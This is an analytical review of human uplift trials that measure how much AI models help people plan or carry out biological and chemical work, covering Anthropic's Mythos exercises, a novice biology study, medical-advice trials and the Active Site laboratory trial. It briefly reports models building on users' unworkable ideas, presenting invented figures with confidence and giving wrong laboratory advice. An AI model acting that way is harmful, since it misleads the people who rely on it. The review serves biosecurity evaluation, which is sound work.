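Anthropic measures uplift against what people could have achieved with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. An internet-only group in 2026 is an imperfect substitute because the web has changed since then. Comparing Mythos Preview with the internet counts all the help that AI provides, including help people could already get from older models. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more relevant to the extra risk from releasing one more model, and it showed a gain of 2.3 fewer critical failures.

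### Scenario exercises and expert ratings

Anthropic also calls some exercises without a control group "uplift trials." In one, for Mythos Preview, it gave ten PhD-level biologists access to the model and up to 16 hours to devise a scenario for a catastrophic biological attack. External graders found no plan that both drew heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes built on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it.

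Experts who worked with the same model in red-team exercises did better, and most produced a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps. Knowing the field probably helped them steer the model away from bad ideas. But the experts judged their own plans, while independent graders assessed the biologists' plans, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

More than a dozen experts took part in that red-teaming. Their median rating of the model's help was 2 on Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale, where a 2 means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts said the model helped most with subjects the user knew least about. One pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field, so the model may only have seemed more helpful there.

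Two months later, Anthropic reported a larger set of exercises for Mythos 5, the model it also released with extra safeguards as Fable 5. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, wrote catastrophic scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. These exercises also had no control group.

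A chemistry trial did have a control group. Ten PhD chemists each designed a novel chemical agent on paper, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no scores. With groups this small, only an almost complete separation would be convincing. If the model made no difference, the three people without it would still take the bottom three places in one of every 120 trials on average, and any overlap would make chance a more plausible explanation. The chemists also found arithmetic errors that they had to correct by hand, and invented figures that the model presented as confidently as those it had looked up.

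Anthropic's strongest evidence about Mythos 5 came from an earlier version of the crop-disease exercise it later ran for Mythos 5.1. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists took part, each paired with an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

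Because all six teams had the model, nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The sample was also very small. If all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, and they could do so fairly often even if specialists had a modest advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, with two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead. Graders could not reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Together, the exercises suggest that generalists can come close to specialists on this task when both have a model, but they do not show how much of that is due to the model.

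The graders of the June exercise estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If they were even roughly right, the model saved a great deal of time, which a quality score would not measure. But the estimate was not tested against a control group.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published expert ratings and the repeated crop exercise, but no comparison with people who lacked the model. The biology red-teamers who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 either as helpful as Mythos 5 or less helpful. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, most of Anthropic's case that the model cannot replace rare experts depends on weaknesses that people found in red-teaming. Those weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement, are evidence about the model, but they are less informative about uplift,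 because an adviser with poor judgement may still be much better than no adviser.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". This is a stronger claim than the human exercises support. In those exercises, people with the model wrote better plans or worked faster, and experts considered the help substantial, but the biological plans still had critical gaps.

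Other developers have published much less of this kind of evidence. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 had mentioned a trial with novices that year but gave no results. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 is therefore still unusual among developers' trials because it describes its random assignment, blind grading and statistical tests in detail.

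### What a grade can show

Grading a plan tests whether a person can gather the right information, put it in order and avoid mistakes that an expert can see on paper. These tasks are real obstacles, and the trials since 2025 indicate that models make them easier. Anthropic emphasises that a significant gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out. It also could not test whether the biological designs from its exercises would work, so "feasible" in its results means that experts judged a design feasible.

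The errors that graders find also offer limited reassurance. Participants had two or three days and submitted one plan, while a real attacker could try a step, see it fail and return to the model with the result, possibly for months. An attacker could fix some critical failures this way but not others, and graders cannot tell which from a written plan.

In 2024, Anthropic ran an early laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, because everyone did surprisingly well. The pilot was too small, and its procedures too easy, to show much about harder work. But it raises the possibility that written tests exaggerate how much a model helps with simple tasks, which people can manage without one once they have the equipment in front of them.

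Grades also depend on how much detail the rubric rewards. When Mythos 5 scored slightly below its predecessor on an automated virology task, Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps the rubric gave marks for, not to a loss of capability. In an uplift trial, a participant who pastes in a model's long answer may likewise gain marks for details that a competent person would leave out, which would overstate uplift.

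Outsiders cannot check how often this happens, because developers keep the tasks and rubrics private. They have good reason to, since a detailed marking scheme for a weapons plan would help an attacker. Anthropic gives its full assessment to its external testing partners, which allows some scrutiny. Scrutiny matters because readers cannot tell, for example, how Deloitte's revision of the acquisition rubric affected Anthropic's published results. The ratio of 1.53 for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, comes from the revised version.

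Much of the uncertainty comes from details that Anthropic could publish without revealing anything about weapons: each participant's total score, how it assigned people to groups, what its ± figures mean and whether graders knew who had used the model. With groups of 6 to 12 people, those details largely determine how much confidence a difference in average scores deserves.

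## Why do people with a model often score below the model alone?

When researchers give the same task to people with a model and to the model alone, the model alone often scores higher. Those people don't use all of the model's ability, so uplift could grow as they get better at using it, even without a better model.

### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models. They recruited 57 novices. Ten, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, spent two months answering written questions, alternating between questions with models and questions without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each usually did one longer task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to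 the model group or the control group.

People in the model group could consult several models and compare the answers. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The control group had the internet without AI. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per VCT question to 13 hours for the longest task.

The table gives average scores from seven of the eight sets of tasks. A dash means the researchers had no such result or gave no figure for it.

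| Test | Control group | Model group | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best model) |
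| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |
| ABC-Bench (one of three coding tasks) | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |

The novices with models beat the control group on seven of the eight sets, and beat the experts on three of the four that had expert scores. However, the experts had no model, and the novices had three to six times as long per VCT question. A virologist with the same time and models might well have outscored the novices.

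On the molecular biology test, models alone scored almost twice as high as novices who used them. On VCT, the novices would probably have done better if they had copied the answers of o3 (43.8% in SecureBio's tests) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.6%), which received a third of their messages. Comparing the novices with the best model is a little unfair, since they could not know in advance which model would be best. On the pathogen test, the novices matched the average model.

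Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, was the clearest exception, because the novices beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the study used only 18 questions from this test, so the novices' lead was little more than one question. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this test early because some participants found the questions online.

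Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in several parts, was the only set on which the model group did not do better than the control group. The model group's average was slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think the models had less to add because everyone was given the key published paper. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so they marked people on seven criteria instead of ten in one part. Both groups had the same instructions, so the omission probably doesn't explain why they scored alike. But the comparison with models alone is unreliable, because the researchers marked the models on all ten criteria and gave them zero whenever they refused.

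### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The study's headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% among novices with models, a risk ratio of roughly 3.4. Taken literally, the headline would imply accuracy of about 21% (4.16 × 5%) with models.

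The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If the control group's true rate is 5%, the model group's rate would be between 12% and 27%, a risk ratio of 2.4 to 5.3, which is a substantial improvement even at the low end.

The study has weaknesses that the interval doesn't capture. Only ten people answered the written questions, so one or two unusual participants could have shifted the results. They also alternated between conditions, so they may have used something they learned from a model on a later question without one, which would make uplift look smaller. Everyone knew whether they had a model, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, and people who expected to do badly without one may have tried less hard. Some participants had experience in testing or prompting models, so complete beginners might have fallen further below the models' own scores.

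### Medical advice

The clearest case outside misuse comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them what kind of care to seek and which conditions might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used search engines or trusted health websites.

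Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the level of care about as well as the control group, but uplift was negative for naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with models succeeded at this, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%.

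The scoring may exaggerate the gap between participants and models. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers test the model alone. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five newer models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time in a constrained format and 70.1% of the time in a more natural one. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a larger effect when people and models answered the same multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. When the model had to reply with a single letter, its score differed from the score of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. When it could answer freely, the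 difference fell to 10 points.

### Missing context and poor choices

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a relevant condition came up at any point in each conversation, which helps to show where people went wrong:

| Relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
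| The person's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second suggests that people often left out information the model needed. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

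The drop from the second row to the third suggests that people had trouble choosing among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

About half of the people who failed to name a relevant condition had seen one in the conversation. Chang and colleagues found a smaller share when they examined more than 300 conversations in which a person wrongly answered a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related but different question or left out essential details. Choosing an answer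 from the conversation may have been easier in this study because each question had a single correct answer, while the medical chatbots usually offered several plausible conditions.

Refusals are a less likely explanation for the gap in biology. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They inferred this from participants' written notes, though, and some may have met refusals without mentioning them.

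### Too much trust and too little

People can also score lower because they trust a model too much or too little, and these two errors call for opposite remedies. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a model's wrong answers and under-reliance as rejecting its correct ones.

The biology study points more towards under-reliance. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half said they were unsure which model to believe. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This doesn't prove that deference raised their scores, because people may defer more on easier questions, where the models agree.

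Under-reliance could produce a gap as large as the one on the molecular biology test. Suppose a novice would get 5% of the questions right alone and the model gets 49.2% right. If the novice accepts half of the model's answers, without being able to tell right ones from wrong ones, they score 0.5 × 49.2% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 27%. The real novices scored 25.3%. Other explanations could produce the same figure, but the example shows that checking answers can lower the score when the person checking knows much less than the model. To beat the model, the novice would have to reject its wrong answers more often than its right ones and replace them with better answers.

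Novices are not well equipped to do this. When participants in the biology study said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without them.

In other experiments, people relied on the model too much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment that asked about details so minor that models usually got them wrong. People who could consult a model became less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. For someone planning an attack, over-reliance could be the worse mistake, because one confident error can ruin a project that otherwise went well.

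Expertise in the subject does not always close the gap. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians had enough medical knowledge to judge the model's suggestions, but using it barely raised their scores.

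*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students did much better with a model, making the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% without one. Nearly all of them had used language models before, which may have helped, but they had much more room to improve than the physicians. In one case involving a rare disease, 85.3% of students with the model found the diagnosis and nobody in the control group did.

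### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second model play the user. If this worked, they could estimate uplift before every release without running a trial.

Bean and colleagues tested the idea by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. Their choices of care were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing care, and did not predict which ones they would find hard when naming conditions.

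Studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, have found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found the simulated ones too cooperative, which raised the agents' success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, so researchers cannot correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

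Training a user simulator on real conversations helps it predict real users' results. When Chang and colleagues tested this on new questions, training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' results from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. But the scores of the models alone, answering freely, already had correlations of 0.49 and 0.61 with real users' results. For the weaker model, then, the trained simulator predicted those results only slightly better than a test with no user.

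A simulator for misuse testing would probably need conversations from novices attempting relevant biological tasks. Researchers would have to run something close to an uplift trial to collect them.

### What a practised user could gain

On a written test, a user could close much of the gap with very little practice. Someone who pasted in each molecular biology question and copied the answer would score about 49% instead of 25%. An uplift trial that uses such questions could therefore underestimate what its participants would achieve a few months later, once they learned to trust the model more.

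A real project is harder than a benchmark because the user has to word the questions, which takes some knowledge of the field. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of students doing data analysis, found that models could remove the advantage of technical experience under time pressure, but sustained success still depended on technical skill. A novice who has only learned to prompt well may therefore remain some way below the score a model gets on questions written by experts.

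The gap may be smaller for people who already know the field. In Anthropic's virology protocol trial, biologists with Mythos Preview made about as many critical failures on average as the model did alone. Developers could narrow the gap for novices by training models to ask for missing information, as a doctor does with a patient. This would make models more useful to ordinary users, but it would also make them more helpful to would-be attackers who don't know what to ask.

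People sometimes improve on the model's own score, so it is not an upper limit. Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model almost always got wrong alone but that a person using it got right. In nearly half of these cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, which suggests that the person's prompts had helped. In the rest, the person reached the right answer without the model ever giving it. This happened more often with the weaker model, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot.

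People's contributions, good and bad, can also hide differences between models. Tested alone, GPT-4o outscored Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points on average, but people using GPT-4o outscored people using Llama by only 5 to 9 points. A developer that tested two models on inexperienced users might conclude that the newer one added little risk, even though a more practised user would get much more out of it.

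## Does access to a model help novices in the laboratory?

In the largest laboratory trial published so far, novices with AI models were no more likely to complete the main set of tasks than novices with only the internet. Those with AI models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but too few people completed the whole set to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Participants had to do laboratory work, whereas those in planning trials only produce written plans. To follow up its inconclusive pilot with eight people, Anthropic co-sponsored the study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

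### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, Massachusetts, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so "novice" here means someone new to laboratory work, not necessarily to biology. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. There were five tasks:

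- Micropipetting: measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
- Cell culture: keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations
- Molecular cloning: assembling pieces of DNA into a larger molecule
- Virus production: producing a harmless virus in human cells
- RNA quantification: measuring how much of a particular RNA molecule a sample contains

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production. Together they serve as a proxy for reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

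Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the equipment. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the control group. The control group could search the web and watch videos, but filters blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could message people or post questions on forums. The model group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use models before the random assignment. Four people in the control group later reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out changed none of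 the conclusions.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the assessors did not. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and two coordinators with no role in the assessment shuffled the two groups' samples together before testing. The assessors judged success mainly from instrument readings, which depend less on opinion than the rubrics used in planning trials.

### Completing the core tasks

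The trial's preregistered primary outcome was the share of people who succeeded at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time.

This result is too imprecise to show that the models had no effect. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling. One more success in the model group would have made the two groups' rates almost equal, and two more would have put the model group ahead.

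The control group had five successes, so at least 13 people in the model group would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant under the trial's own test, a rate more than two and a half times as high. If the model had truly doubled a novice's chance of success, the trial would probably not have found a significant difference. The researchers had expected many more people to succeed in both groups, and according to METR (2026), the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions about it.

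### Results for each task

The researchers also planned to compare the groups on the individual tasks, where more people succeeded. The table includes everyone who was randomly assigned and counts people who dropped out before succeeding as failures.

| Task | Control group | Model group | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
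| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% in the model group and 55.3% in the control group.

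A planned supporting analysis covered only the 128 people with full attendance, which generally meant at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 51 of the 64 people with access to models succeeded at cell culture (79.7%), compared with 40 of the 64 without access (62.5%). The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.025).

The model group's lead is 11 people in both analyses, with 53 successes to 42 among everyone and 51 to 40 among full attenders. The second analysis leaves out 25 people, of whom only four had succeeded, two in each group. The same lead is therefore larger relative to the number of people counted, but this doesn't show that models help people who persist.

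The models probably helped with cell culture, but the statistical analysis gives two more reasons not to treat the evidence as firm. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would double the P value for full attenders to about 0.05. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks, arguing that each measured a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after micropipetting would have required a P value below 0.0125.

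The model group also tended to succeed at cell culture sooner. Half of the group had succeeded by day 31, while the control group took until day 45 to reach that point. If people who never succeeded are counted as taking the whole study, the model group was about six days faster on average (P = 0.02). People with models also typically needed fewer attempts, three instead of four for cell culture and five instead of eight for micropipetting. Participants could work on several tasks at once, so the number of days is only a rough measure of how quickly they learned any one task.

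### Partial progress

Counting only successes treats someone who nearly finished a task the same as someone who never started. The researchers therefore registered a milestone for each task in advance. A larger share of the model group reached the milestone in cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%). In virus production, 13% of each group reached it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

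The milestones were not very good measures of partial progress. Most came late in the task, so they missed early differences. The virus production milestone measured a different property of the sample than the final test did. In the model group, 14 people passed the final test, but only 10 reached the milestone.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached every step except the final step of cloning. Active Site's summary of the trial instead counts 17 steps, with the model group ahead on 16.

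A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if each step were an independent coin toss, in which case a score that high would come up about once in 180,000 tries. The steps are not independent, because only people who pass the early steps can reach the later ones, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. The same people also attempted all four tasks.

The researchers dealt with the first problem by using only the furthest step each person reached on each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to models helped people get further. This is reasonable evidence of some benefit, though for the task with the weakest evidence there is still nearly a one in five chance that there was none.

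The step analysis suggests that models help people get started. That could matter in the long run, since someone who has begun a task is more likely to finish it eventually. But some of the early steps were easy to complete. The first only required participants to report that they had started, and another only required them to request materials, whether or not they were the right ones. In cloning, the model group made its first requests sooner but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the control group. This may be partly because the models frequently gave participants incorrect advice, as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports.

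### Combining the tasks

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, but the trial produced 765 results, one for each person on each of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues combined these in a Bayesian model, which gives a probability for each possible size of effect. They added this analysis after low success rates had weakened the tests they originally planned.

The method lets each task have its own difficulty and its own effect of AI access, but assumes that the effects are related, so results from other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, it gave a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

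For completing all three core tasks, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. It may seem odd to estimate a benefit when fewer people in the model group finished. Multiplying the success rates for the three tasks helps to explain it:

- Control group = 0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118 ≈ 1.2%
- Model group = 0.688 × 0.156 × 0.182 ≈ 2.0%

If success on each task were independent, the model group would have completed all three about 1.6 times as often as the other group. Both groups completed all three much more often than independence would predict, because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks and because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The individual task results therefore suggest a modest overall benefit, but only nine participants completed all three tasks, so chance could easily have reversed it.

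Hong and colleagues compared four versions of their statistical model and chose between them by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. They did this to limit the risk of picking a favourable analysis after the fact. All four versions gave broadly similar combined estimates, but their estimates for individual tasks differed more.

### Why the upper bound matters

The combined estimate does not establish that the models helped, because its interval includes 1. The interval's upper end is more informative. If the statistical model is roughly right, mid-2025 AI models are unlikely to have made an average novice more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. (The interval for the primary outcome happens to have the same upper end.) Someone who knew before the trial only that models outscored virologists on written tests could reasonably have expected a much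 larger effect.

Whether the effect is modest or very large matters for policy. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* project, respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 result makes a fivefold uplift unlikely for the models and participants tested.

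The bound applies to one task, and gains can accumulate over a project. If a model raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of nearly 2.9. The estimate for the core tasks was lower, but a real project would have many more steps. The bound also describes an average, so a few people could have benefited far more. The researchers looked for such people in the cell culture results and found no sign that the benefit depended on reasoning ability or on previous experience with biology or language models. With so few participants, however, they could have missed a small or moderate difference. They also caution against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk."

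Researchers can use the control group's success rates to plan later trials. According to METR, experts had disagreed widely about how much novices could do unaided. More than half of the control group learned cell culture from the internet, although the trial's researchers had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Cloning and virus production were harder than expected.

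### What the trial left out

Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into a single project. For safety, the researchers made sure that the product of one task could not be used in the next, and they supplied the DNA for virus production themselves. The researchers also simplified some tasks, especially cloning, and chose a virus that cannot reproduce on its own and that biologists generally consider easier to build than influenza. Someone who succeeded at all three core tasks had therefore not shown that they could build a dangerous virus.

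These omissions make the trial's success rates a poor guide to real ones, but it is unclear whether the trial overstated or understated uplift. Finding suppliers and planning a project depend heavily on information, and in recent planning trials, people with models have done much better than people with only the internet. A trial that included this work might find more uplift. But each added stage is also another chance for a novice to fail, with or without a model.

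Other conditions of the trial probably made the tasks harder than they would be for a determined person outside it. Participants had eight weeks, could not study the tasks outside their sessions, and could not ask anyone for help. Some tasks became available later, which left less time for them. Participants also chose which tasks to work on and had to pass some before starting others, so the results for individual tasks reflect those choices and requirements as well as the direct effect of the models.

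### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found a possible benefit but was far too small to confirm it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, with five people in each group. The task was a routine three-day procedure in which bacteria produce a human protein.

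| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed the procedure within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The gap between the groups was widest at the first attempt, but even that is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would give the ChatGPT group a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

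Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude more generally that uplift studies should not rely on statistical tests at all. They argue that participants differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend that researchers instead record in detail what participants do, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage, to learn how a model changes their behaviour. In their view, regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies.

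The researchers' own observations revealed two problems that a success rate would not have shown. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but people then lost time reading its long answers. Watching where people struggled also led the researchers to suggest that a developer could reduce misuse by having models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment.

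The argument is convincing for a trial of ten people but less so as a general rule, because a larger randomised trial can measure an average effect despite differences between participants. Developers also face yes-or-no decisions about whether to release a model and which safeguards to apply. Active Site's trial combined a formal test of the primary outcome with a detailed record of how far people got. It would have been better if it had followed the Los Alamos recommendation to divide a procedure into stages that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Everyone would then have provided evidence about every stage. Instead, people who failed at cell culture provided none about their ability to produce a virus.

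### British studies and missing trials

Britain's AI Security Institute has also run laboratory studies but has published very little about them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates or control group results, so readers cannot tell how many would have succeeded without a model.

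The link between heavier model use and success is also hard to interpret. Keen participants may both use a model more and work harder, and people who get further have more to ask about. In Active Site's trial, heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The odds ratio was 1.39 (interval 0.71 to 2.73), which does not rule out a link like the one AISI reports.

In a written task reported by AISI, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). In Active Site's virus production task, the odds ratio was about 1.7, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The studies differed in their tasks and participants, but the contrast is what we would expect if models help people more with writing a procedure than with carrying it out.

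Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares trained biologists with and without a model. Trained biologists could benefit more or less than novices, because they are better at spotting bad advice but have less to learn. METR points out that trials with teams of experts would be substantially harder to run, especially if the task were to create something new. Experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work could be more dangerous.

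No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published either. The newest models in Active Site's trial were GPT-5, which participants could use for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1, for the last five days.

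## What explains the weak result in the laboratory?

Models that outscored virologists on written tests gave novices little measurable help in Active Site's trial. This may be partly due to chance, since the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. Researchers have also proposed that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that people cannot learn from text, that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice, or that participants did not use the models well.

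Each explanation implies a different forecast. If hands-on skill was the obstacle, better models would add little uplift. If bad advice was the obstacle, uplift has probably grown with the models released since. If people used the models poorly, uplift should grow as they get more practice. The last two explanations overlap, because a vague question can lead a model to give a wrong answer.

### How participants used the models

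Most people in the model group used the models heavily. Hong and colleagues counted an average of 23 prompts per person per day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. Individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) over the eight weeks.

About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a model a problem that a novice doesn't know how to describe. The true share may be lower, because the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. The researchers couldn't export records of files uploaded to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the tokens.

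It is unclear whether more images would have helped. Only cell culture had enough successes to check this, and there the researchers found no link between uploading images and success. The odds of success changed by a factor of 0.95 for each standard deviation increase in images uploaded (95% interval 0.59 to 1.52). Heavier use of the models did not significantly predict success either. A real benefit could still be hidden in these figures, because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions and send more images. Luca Righetti of METR, who worked on the trial, thinks more data is needed to know whether images help.

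Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, more easily from a demonstration than from text. But the control group had no models to compare with YouTube, and the model group divided its votes among several models. YouTube received more votes than any single model, but may not have received more than all of them combined.

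If video teaches these skills well, that would help explain the small difference between the groups. Both groups had YouTube, so a model could add only what the videos left out.

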